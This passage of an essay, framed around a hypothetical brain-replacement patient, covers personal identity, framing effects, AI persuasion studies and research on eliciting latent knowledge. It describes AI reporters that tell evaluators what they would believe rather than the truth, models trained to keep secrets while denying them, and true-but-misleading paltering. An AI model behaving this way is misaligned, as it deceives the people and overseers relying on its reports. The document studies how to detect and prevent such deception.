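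Before the experiment, A and B hear that one of the people who come out will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each must choose, selfishly, who gets which. Suppose A wants the money to go to the B-body-person, and B wants it to go to the A-body-person. The experimenter gives it to the A-body-person and tortures the B-body-person, who remembers making A's choice and complains that this isn't what he chose. The A-body-person remembers making B's choice and is delighted. He might also find that he has a wooden leg, say that he didn't know about it when he agreed to the experiment, and ask for the experiment to be reversed. It seems obvious that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that a man who wants to avoid pain should look after the body that will have his memories.

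Williams then tells another story, in which someone who has you in his power says that you will be tortured tomorrow. You are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation, but that doesn't reassure you, since people can be tortured without expecting it. He says that you will have forgotten everything else too, that you will have false memories of another life, and finally that these memories will match a real man's life, because the machine will copy them from his brain. Each addition seems to make things worse, and none gives you a reason to stop fearing the pain.

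This is one side of the same experiment, in the case where the experimenter tortures the A-body-person and gives the money to the B-body-person. The story about the choice suggested that A goes where his memories go, so he would escape the torture and get the money. The story about the threat suggests that he stays with his body and suffers the torture. Williams finds two differences in how the stories are told. The man who makes the threat keeps saying "you", and he mentions B only as the source of the false memories, not as someone who will wake up with A's memories.

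Williams doubts that the word "you" is a trick. You seem to understand each prediction, and your fear rests on the reasonable idea that a change in your memories or character doesn't stop you from feeling pain. Someone might object that the real deception is leaving out B's body, because the person who wakes up in it is you. Williams answers with six cases in which A hears in advance what will happen and the A-body-person is then tortured.

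1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. His character changes, and he gets false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They fit B because the machine copied them from B's brain, leaving B unchanged.
6. The machine also gives B the character and memories that A had.

Nearly everyone would be afraid in case 1, and no later step seems to give A a reason to stop being afraid. Cases 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to somebody else, since A's body is treated the same in both. If A's fear should disappear in case 6 because he will be in B's body, then the person tortured in case 5 isn't A either, since he is exactly the same as the person tortured in case 6. A would then not exist anywhere in case 5, and we would have to find the earlier step at which he ceased to exist.

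Parfit later extended this series to cases where the body is replaced as well, using Greta Garbo, and concluded that the middle cases have no answer. Williams had already considered the advice to accept that some cases are borderline. He thought it might comfort an observer but was useless to A, who is wondering whether to be afraid. A cannot expect pain that is indeterminately his. If he imagines the torture from the inside, he has assumed that it will happen to him, and if he refuses to imagine it, he has assumed that it won't. Williams tentatively suggests that if A chooses selfishly, he should pass the pain to the B-body-person.

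Ninan's *Williams on the self and the future* (2021) focuses on the claim that imagining the case in the first person supports the bodily theory and imagining it in the third person supports the psychological one. This is a serious difficulty for an AI writing to Ruth before her operation. "You will sleep through every session, and by December you will have forgotten 600 episodes" is the story about the threat without the pain. "Over the year, surgeons will build an electronic brain, and the December patient will remember 1,400 of the January patient's episodes" invites her to regard the December patient as someone else, because two labels suggest two people even if the AI says that they mark dates. Even if the AI describes both prospects in the same neutral words, Ruth will probably imagine waking up in December, or fail to, and so decide without noticing whether the December patient is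 her. The AI can at least tell her that this is likely to happen.

### What people conclude from true statements

Wording can change people's judgements about ordinary numbers as well as about Williams's strange machine. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose to save 200. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Seventy-eight per cent of this group chose the gamble, though the two pairs of programmes have the same outcomes.

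Later researchers found the effect again, but it was usually smaller. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original. Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of framing experiments found an even smaller average effect. Some of the effect may come from how people interpret the words. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will, and David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect vanished when the question said "exactly 200". Two years later, another group removed the ambiguity and still found the effect. Kühberger had earlier found no such effect when each option stated both how many people would live and how many would die.

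An AI can apply that last finding whenever it reports a share. The table below states four facts from Ruth's record, each in two ways.

| Fact | Sounds like survival | Sounds like death |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test | The patient can still describe 1,400 episodes out of 2,000. | Of 2,000 episodes, 600 have gone. |
| Healthy people | The patient remembers 82 per cent as many episodes as a healthy person would. | The patient has forgotten twice as many episodes as a healthy person would. |
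| Neurons | Each electronic neuron has the connections of the living one it replaced. | None of the neurons that were alive in January remain. |
| The bleed | For 361 days, the two halves of the brain exchanged signals normally. | For four days, there may have been two streams of experience. |

Every entry is true, but even the word "still" in the first row suggests that the patient is the same person who once had those memories. An AI can easily give both versions of the memory test result, because each follows from the other. The two sentences about neurons report different facts, so an AI that gave only one could mislead the sister even though what it said was true.

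Todd Rogers and colleagues studied this way of misleading people in 2017 and called it paltering. In their example, a negotiator expects flat sales next year after ten years of growth. When a buyer asks about next year, the negotiator answers that sales have grown consistently for ten years. People who paltered in the experiments thought it more honest than lying, because they had said only true things. The people they misled judged it about as harshly as a lie. Palterers could get better deals, but if the other side found out, they risked losing its trust.

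Suppose that Ruth's sister asks, "Does she remember me?" The AI replies that Ruth can describe 1,400 of 2,000 episodes. If most of the missing 600 are about the sister, the reply is true but misleads her. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal this. A better test is to ask the sister afterwards what she believes and compare her answer with the record.

### Winning by weight of facts

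An AI that picks fair words and mentions both sides may also need to consider how many facts it gives. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities found that language models persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). In their study, 76,977 people in Britain talked or read about political issues, most of them in conversation with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Of the eight strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to moral values, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra checkable claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the message to the individual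 added less than half a point on average.

Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it used the information strategy, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better.

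The following year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human experts, including 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

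The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 in a conversation to about 12, and it then did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

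When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is not very reassuring for Ruth's family, because the sister may have arranged a funeral or settled with the insurer long before then.

It is less clear that facts change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. Models with the information strategy were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. They still raised signing by 16 points. Facts about what an action would achieve can also affect whether people take it. In the experiments with human experts, an AI that described the concrete results of small donations raised far more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. So a list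 of facts about neurons might affect what the sister believes about Ruth more than whether she invites the December patient to Christmas dinner. But a verdict is a belief, and these facts change beliefs more reliably than actions.

All these systems had instructions to persuade, and nobody in the experiments was deciding whether a person had survived. An AI meant only to inform might have less effect, especially if it gives facts on both sides. The 2025 experiments also suggest that a written report would sway readers less than a chat. A static 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about seven points, and a conversation moved them by 41 per cent more.

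Giving the same number of facts on each side would not make a report neutral, because the evidence may be lopsided and the count depends on how the AI divides it. "The patient recognises her sister, tells Ruth's jokes and describes the wedding" can be three facts or one fact about copied memories. "None of the living neurons remain" can likewise be one fact or 86 billion. An AI could group facts that have the same cause, count each group once, and show the separate facts to anyone who wants them. This would stop a reader from mistaking a long list for a strong case.

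### Two tellings, a fixed list, or answers on request

Williams's own method was to put both tellings side by side. The AI could do this for Ruth, writing one page in the second person about what will happen to her body and another in the third person about where her memories and plans will go. She would see that her reaction depends on the telling, which a single page would hide. Williams himself read both and was still "not in the least clear" which option it would be wise to take. The remedy also depends on whether the AI writes the two pages equally well, and on which page comes first. (Having two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts is another matter, since each would be trying to win.)

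The clinic could measure the effect of order by showing the pages to a large number of volunteers, with a coin toss deciding which page each of them reads first. If 62 per cent said "she survived" after reading the page about memories first, and 47 per cent after reading the page about the body first, the order would account for the 15-point difference. The same test works for any choice that should make no difference, such as whether to write "1,400 kept" or "600 lost". It can show that a report is not neutral, but it can't show that one is, because both versions may share a bias.

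A checklist fixed in advance deals with the problem of choosing which facts to report. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register beforehand, partly so that nobody can report only favourable results. Similarly, the clinic could decide before any operation that every report will cover memories, plans, living tissue, causes, second copies and feelings, always in the same order and units. The AI could not then leave out the question of a second brain because the answer was awkward. People who disagree about survival should write the list together, each adding the facts that could change their own verdict. Writing it together is close to Alexandrova's rule about consulting the people affected, and it also forces the group to choose the baselines that a figure for harm depends on.

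A fixed list still reflects what people thought important when they wrote it. A list written before electronic neurons would be unlikely to include the question of whether the two halves of the brain had separate experiences for four days. So the list needs a last heading for any other fact that could change somebody's verdict, and the AI must again use its judgement to fill it in. That section should be short enough for someone to check against the log.

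The AI could also say very little and answer questions as they come, to avoid overwhelming the reader. But in the earlier tests of AI that supplied evidence on request, people rarely asked for it. They also can't ask about things they have never imagined, and the sister would not think to ask whether there is another copy of Ruth's brain in Jakarta. Answering questions also creates a conversation, the format in which AI persuaded people most.

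These remedies work better together. The report would begin with the fixed list, give each share in both halves, and leave the rest for questions. When the sister asks something, the AI should answer what she wants to know and include any fact she would be angry to discover later. If she asks whether the December patient remembers her, the answer should begin with the holidays and quarrels that are missing.

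## Is an AI easier to keep honest about detailed facts than about verdicts?

Even a well-designed report will mislead Ruth's sister if the AI doesn't say what it knows. Suppose the clinic's AI has two parts. A predictor works out what the electronic neurons did and what the patient will be able to do, and a reporter reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. The clinic trains the reporter on past operations that experts have examined, rewarding it when its answers match theirs.

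Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, whether or not it is true. In most operations nobody could tell them apart. The log records that the device copied the connections behind the memory of a childhood holiday, the patient can describe the holiday, and the experts conclude that the patient kept the memory. Both reporters give that answer and receive the reward. But suppose that in one operation the copying failed, and the software filled the gap with a plausible guess and logged a success. The patient now describes a beach that the family never visited. The direct translator reports that the memory is gone, while the human simulator reports that the patient kept it, because anyone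 who read the log would think so.

### Two maps from the AI's world to ours

In 2021 Christiano wrote the difference down as two maps. Let s′ be a state of the world as the AI models it, and s a state as a person models it. Answer(q, s) is the answer to question q when the world is in state s. The direct translator needs a map c, which takes each of the AI's states to the human state that matches it. It then gives

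Answer(q, c(s′)).

The human simulator goes by way of the evidence. It works out what the log and the cameras would show in state s′, written O′(s′), and then what a person who saw this would believe:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Here O(s) is what the person would expect to see in state s, and P is the person's probabilities. The simulator gives Answer(q, c\*(s′)). Both formulas leave out the AI's own uncertainty about which state the world is in. When the log is right, c and c\* lead to the same answer, but when it is wrong, c leads to "lost" and c\* to "kept".

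Rewarding checked answers doesn't favor either map, so training may produce whichever is simpler to learn. The direct translator has to translate between the AI's model of the world and a person's, which may have little in common. The human simulator can skip that translation if it has a person's model of the world. Christiano thought it very plausible that the simulator is simpler, although he was not confident in the argument.

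### Asking about connections instead of survival

Suppose the clinic trains the reporter on the question "Did the patient survive?" Experts who have read the same record will disagree, so the clinic must decide whose answer to reward. If it rewards the majority answer, the best-scoring reporter will be a human simulator that predicts the vote. If the question is indeterminate, there is no fact for a direct translator to translate, so training on such verdicts can only teach an AI what people say.

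It is better to train an AI on questions like "Which connections did the device copy, and what did it copy them from?" than on verdicts. Engineers who looked closely enough would agree on the answer, so a wrong answer is clearly wrong. The answers also have to be consistent with each other. For example, the page about Ruth attributed 600 missing episodes to ordinary forgetting, the bleed and copying errors. If the clinic asked for the same 600 by month or by brain region, the totals would have to match. An AI that made up each answer separately would soon contradict itself.

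But a human simulator would pass this test. It bases every answer on the single account of events that an expert would form from the log, so its mistakes are consistent with each other. Christiano considered a subtler check that compares slightly different cases. Suppose the log falsely records a success, and we then add an impossible time stamp to it. The direct translator's answer is still that the memory is gone. The simulator's answer changes from "kept" to "lost", because an expert would now notice that something was wrong with the log. Whether the device copied a connection shouldn't depend on a time stamp, so the change reveals the simulator. Christiano could not turn this into a training method, because it is hard to say which changes in an AI's own model count as small.

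A simpler method is to spot-check the answers. If 5 per cent of the reporter's detailed answers are false and engineers check 60 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. They must draw the 60 from all the answers, including those that would take a week to check, because a human simulator is right about everything that people can easily see. With verdicts, engineers have only one answer for each patient and no instrument to check it.

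However, fewer people can answer detailed questions. Anyone in Ruth's family can say whether they think she survived, but perhaps only a dozen engineers could say whether a connection is a good copy, and they would be slow, so the clinic would have far fewer examples to train the reporter on. It might be tempted to use the log as the answer key, which would teach the reporter to repeat the log.

The map c may also have to be longer, since it must locate every memory, plan and pain in the predictor's calculations. How much longer depends on the predictor. If the predictor already tracks individual connections, c can almost look up whether the device copied a particular connection, but it needs the long rule to report whether she remembers the wedding. The AI may be easiest to keep honest at the level of detail its own model uses, which may not be the level that helps the sister.

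Some detailed questions are contested too, such as whether an electronic connection with 93 per cent of the old one's strength is the same connection. The AI can avoid this question by reporting the 93 per cent. It can't avoid the question of pain this way, because "pain" is a bedrock concept, and no expert can check the answer.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

In June 2026, Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward, Paul Rapoport, Tom Everitt and Jon Richens proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback never contains a mistake.

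In the formal model, the world is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The AI observes some of the variables and answers a question about a variable by giving a value. It is honest if it gives the value that it considers most probable. An evaluator scores the reply 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and 0 otherwise. An AI is robustly capable in a set of situations if it gives the best-scoring replies in all of them.

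The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one in some other situation. The second is that the training method doesn't favor any of the AIs that are robustly capable in training over the others, so as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these conditions, the method may produce an AI that reports the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human.

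The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and matching the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training, both goals reward the same replies, so an AI whose only goal is to match the evaluator gets full marks. When the evaluator is wrong, the goals reward different replies, and this AI repeats the evaluator's mistake. Nothing in the method favored an honest AI, so it may have produced this one instead.

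A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Under some further technical conditions, every robustly capable AI trained by such an evaluator is an evaluation simulator. In the clinic, experts who always believe the log make predictable mistakes, because they mark the direct translator down for correct answers when the log is false. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because an AI that can't predict them may still do best by telling the truth.

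Neither proof depends on how detailed the questions are. The main theorem requires only one situation in which the evaluator errs, so the clinic can't avoid the theorem by asking about connections. Detailed questions might help with the companion theorem. People who judge whether a patient is "still herself" may lean towards yes when she is friendly, and an AI could learn to exploit that. Engineers who measure a connection probably have fewer such habits.

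The theorem shows only what *may* happen, not how likely it is. A training method might favour honest AIs for some other reason, for example if they turned out to be simpler after all. The result also covers only methods that base feedback on an AI's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might give feedback using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings.

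They also consider only single best guesses, whereas the page about Ruth gave percentages. Statisticians have scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by stating her true probabilities, but applying one requires finding out what actually happened. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI share the same variables, so it applies better to "did the device copy this connection?" than to "did she survive?".

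### A dictionary written after the answers

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. To read the predictor's internals, the reporter has to find the interpretation that connects words such as "kept" with the predictor's calculations. During training, the only sign that it has found the right one is that the experts' answers come out true.

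Suppose the predictor has one internal feature for "the device copied the connections", another for "the log records a copy" and another for "the patient can talk about the holiday". These features agree in every operation that the experts examined, so the reporter could use any of them to translate "kept". If it used the log feature, it would accurately report what the predictor represents, but with a meaning of "kept" that nobody intended.

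A reporter could even choose its answers first and then look for an interpretation of its words that makes them true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has at least one such interpretation, and a large network offers plenty of material for building one. So a reporter that never contradicts itself shows only that its sentences could be true of something.

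Detailed questions narrow the choice of dictionary. If the clinic asks separately what the device did, what the log records and what the patient can describe, the reporter needs a different feature for each. One operation with a log that engineers know is false will then expose a reporter that has mixed up these features. The clinic could also train the reporter to agree with researchers who have traced what particular parts of the predictor's network do. The reporter's dictionary would then depend on the network's structure as well as on the experts' answers, but the researchers would have to understand the predictor first.

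### Models with secrets

Experiments on language models suggest that training doesn't always produce the simulator. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For example, a model checking an addition for Bob would approve a result whose first digit was one too high.

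They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while processing text (its activations). A probe trained only on Alice's questions could have learned to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, since for Alice these were the same. In the models' middle layers, probes mostly learned to detect the truth, and they still detected it when the model gave Bob a wrong answer.

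Mallen and colleagues measured how well each probe ranked true statements above false ones. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. These results are encouraging, but the questions had clear answers and the researchers had designed the lies.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave advice suited to a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. Others gave hints about a secret word without saying it, or followed a coded instruction without revealing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Reading the trained models' internals helped the guesser, but the most effective methods used only text. One was to begin the trained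 model's reply with "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence.

### Putting activations into words

A probe answers one question, but a reporter for Ruth's sister would have to answer many. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in English. On the secret-keeping models, these oracles identified the coded instruction 59 per cent of the time and the secret word 21 per cent of the time. The best earlier methods that read a model's internals scored 52 and 4 per cent.

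They also trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as a favourite food. The oracles for openly available models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent before training. The one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Such oracles would be unreliable sources on Ruth's memories, because they are often wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

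When Karvonen and colleagues questioned the biography models directly, the models answered more than 80 per cent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A yes-or-no verdict could therefore miss a fact that an open question would bring out.

More training can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on the activations of a secret-keeping model could lose the ability to detect the concept the model was hiding. The percentages in Ruth's report would need checking too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that language models usually overstate their confidence when they put it into words, unless they have been trained to state it accurately.

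These oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train without such answers. One model turns an activation h into a description z, and another model, AR, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version, ‖h − AR(z)‖². This would save the clinic's engineers a lot of work.

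But this goal doesn't require the description to be true, or even to make sense. The descriptions stay readable because both models are first trained on ordinary summaries of text, and a penalty during training helps keep the language normal. The worry about invented dictionaries is a practical one here, because a description might identify the right activation through a code that only the rebuilding model can decode.

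*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism. But some evidence suggests that the descriptions are not a private code, because a model trained with one describer to rebuild activations from its descriptions could still use much of what another describer wrote.

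Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false descriptions usually had the right theme but the wrong details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king from that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text. This is evidence against the hope that an AI will be most reliable about details. A description of the December patient might correctly say that a seaside holiday is missing, but make up the town and the year. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in a text were more likely to be true, so asking the same question in several places helps.

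The descriptions can also point to a cause that people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

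Another objection is that a describer may simply reconstruct the text the model was reading, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to all such methods. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly answer it in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so these tests may reveal little hidden knowledge in stronger systems.

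Questions about causes were harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last one wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A language model then judged, from a description of Qwen's activations, whether the mark had influenced the answer. Scores on this test improved early in training, but neither further training nor better methods raised them much after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

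The clinic would want to know what would have happened to Ruth without the operation, and a predictor might represent that future explicitly. But an AI that accurately describes what happened may be much less reliable about what would have happened otherwise, and a judgement of harm often depends on that.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the describer for true claims and penalised it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague and full of hedges. An AI under constant pressure never to be wrong about Ruth might likewise report only that she remembers "a number of" episodes.

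### No one tested survival or harm

None of these experiments asked about a contested concept. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, so they chose secret words, sums, ages and languages. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret words for most of its models, and also tried to detect whether training had made a model misbehave. On that second task, its method did better than one that used only the model's outputs, but worse than the best methods available.

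The closest any of them came was to ask whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Instead they checked whether descriptions mentioned testing more often when a situation looked more like a test, and found that the descriptions did. The clinic could similarly check whether reports of pain change with the dose of anaesthetic. A change would show that the reports respond to something the anaesthetic does, but not that anyone is in pain.

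To compare the two directly, researchers would train one reporter on detailed facts and another on verdicts, using the same operations, some of which had false logs. Each reporter would then answer questions about operations whose faults the experts had missed. The researchers would have to choose a definition for the verdicts in advance, such as "more than half of the memories remain", because without one they couldn't say which reporter was wrong.

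## What if there are too many facts for a person to judge?

An honest AI could still give Ruth's sister more facts than she can weigh, and a clearer page would help her. But an AI that plans operations may have thousands of cases to settle, each simple enough on its own, and a clearer page wouldn't help when nobody is free to look at them all.

### Twenty facts and a million pages

Suppose the AI reduces the page about Ruth to twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was a bleed in the brain and whether anyone built a second copy. These can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If the sister spent a minute deciding what she would say about each combination, working eight hours a day with no days off, she would need about six years, or about twelve if there were one more fact.

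She doesn't have to do this to judge Ruth's operation, because only one combination happened. The million combinations matter to someone who writes a rule in advance, such as a legislature that wants insurers to treat all patients alike. Even a legislature can skip most of them. If it holds that only living brain tissue counts, it needs one fact and can ignore the other nineteen. Some combinations can't occur, since a bleed that never happened can't have destroyed any memories. One answer can also settle many others. Suppose that each fact always counts for survival or always counts against it, and that the legislators say "survived" about a page with eight facts against. They must then say the same about every page that differs only in that some or all of those eight facts favor survival, so one decision covers 256 pages.

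People could shorten the work further by giving each of the 20 facts a number of points and setting a pass mark, which takes 21 numbers instead of a million answers. But this works only if a fact is worth the same whatever the other facts are. A patient who can describe Ruth's wedding earns points for memory, and most people would take them back on learning that she had read about it in Ruth's diary. Twenty facts make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and any of these might need its own number. Someone reading a single page about the patient would notice the diary without using any numbers, which is a reason to let people judge real cases as well as write rules.

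### Five thousand plans

Suppose the clinic's AI compares 5,000 ways of carrying out Ruth's operation, which differ in the pace, the drugs and the order in which the surgeons replace her neurons. If Ruth spent five minutes on the facts about each, she would need 52 working days, and she has only a few months left. The AI needs some verdict on each plan to choose one, and Ruth doesn't have time to give them all.

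The usual solution, as in the vault example, is to train a model to predict Ruth's verdicts and use its predictions in the search. Ruth could judge 300 plans in 25 hours and leave the other 4,700 to the model.

But the answers to the unclear cases then depend on what the model learned. Suppose that in all 300 plans the patient keeps either most of her memories and most of her living brain, or little of both. Ruth accepts the first kind and rejects the second. One model could learn from her answers to favor plans that preserve memories, and another to favor plans that preserve living tissue, and both would match all 300 answers. They would disagree about a plan that preserves every memory but no living neurons. Whether that plan counts as survival will depend on which model the training happened to produce, and Ruth will see only where the plan ranked.

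Searching through many plans makes a model's rating errors more serious. If the model badly overrates one plan in a hundred, it overrates 50 out of 5,000 plans, and a search for the highest score is likely to pick one of those 50. Christiano and colleagues call "How good are the consequences of action A?" a natural question to ask an AI, but place it "way outside the scope" of narrow elicitation. They propose their chain of delegates partly to avoid it.

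In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. They asked people whether statements about COVID-19 were true, then asked a model to judge the same statements as each person would. After both had followed a debate between two AIs, a model that had been told the person's age, education, politics and beliefs agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Without those details it agreed 68 per cent of the time, so they made no real difference here. A model trained on hundreds of Ruth's own verdicts might do much better, but her question may not have a right answer, as the COVID-19 statements did, to make agreement more likely.

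A partial remedy is to train several models that all fit Ruth's 300 answers and send her the plans on which they disagree. If they disagree about 200 plans, she has another 17 hours of reading, but all of it is on cases where her opinion is needed. Models that share a mistake will agree with each other, so she should also read the facts about the winning plan before anyone acts on it. That takes five minutes, but it won't catch a good plan that the models rejected.

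### What patients take in from a consent form

The remedies for thousands of cases all end with a person reading a page of facts. Clinical trials have long relied on a similar step, because patients must receive an explanation before they agree to join. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of what participants had understood. About 76 per cent knew that they could leave at any time, and 67 per cent understood the risks and side-effects. Only 55 per cent could name at least one risk, and 52 per cent understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. These proportions had not risen over thirty years.

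Some of the studies questioned people within an hour and others years later, so part of the shortfall may be forgetting. Across the 14 questionnaire studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed in *The reality of informed consent*, the share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent.

The number of facts may not be the main cause of poor understanding. Tam and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with randomisation and placebo, which can each be stated in one sentence. But these ideas are unfamiliar, and they conflict with patients' expectation that a doctor will choose a treatment because it suits them. A shorter form with the same two sentences might have done no better. Ruth's page has similar sentences, such as the one about two possible streams of experience.

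People are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51 per cent of patients rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high on a test. In an Italian study, patients could consult the consent form while they filled in the questionnaire. The share of correct answers about the trial's benefits still ranged from about 35 to 97 per cent, depending on whether patients found the right passage. So the clinic should check what the sister believes against the record, because it would learn little by asking her whether everything is clear.

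### A fingerprint and a jury

Jurors who hear forensic evidence have a task closer to the sister's, because the expert describes the evidence and they give the verdict. The expert can report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had left the fingerprint than if somebody else had. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, a 2025 article on likelihood ratios in court, sets out how the work divides:

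posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The expert supplies only the ratio. The juror multiplies it by her prior odds, which express what she believed before she heard about the fingerprint, to get the posterior odds. Suppose she thinks at first that the suspect is one of about 1,000 people who could equally well have left the print, so her prior odds are roughly 1 to 1,000. A ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) warns that lay people may take a ratio of 100 to mean that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, which would be a probability of 99 per cent.

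Jurors may also ignore the size of a number. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Garrett and colleagues, in which jurors read likelihood ratios for a fingerprint that ranged from 10 to 100,000. The size of the ratio did not significantly change how likely they thought it was that the suspect had left the print. For a juror who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability should be about 1 per cent with a ratio of 10 and 99 per cent with a ratio of 100,000. In 2001 Jonathan Koehler found that people were more likely to believe that DNA came from a suspect when they read a figure as a probability than when they read the same figure as a frequency, such as one person in 1,000.

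*Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes a more recent experiment in which Bali and Martire gave people a whole expert report. People's responses did not differ significantly whether the report used a likelihood ratio, a probability, a verbal phrase or a flat conclusion. Earlier experiments, which used short extracts, had found differences. The review takes the new result as support for likelihood ratios, since they seem to have no disadvantage for readers. But if people respond to a ratio as they do to a flat conclusion, they may be treating the ratio as a verdict, and the division of labour between expert and reader would then make no difference.

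The clinic could run Garrett's test on its own page by giving some volunteers a version in which the patient can describe 1,400 of 2,000 episodes and others a version in which she can describe 400. If both groups are equally likely to say she survived, either they don't care about memory or they aren't taking in the number, and asking them a few questions would show which.

A juror who understands the ratio at least knows to multiply by it, but the sister has no formula for how far 600 missing episodes should move her towards "she died". However precisely an AI states the facts, she must still work out for herself how much weight to give them.

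### Shorter pages and smaller questions

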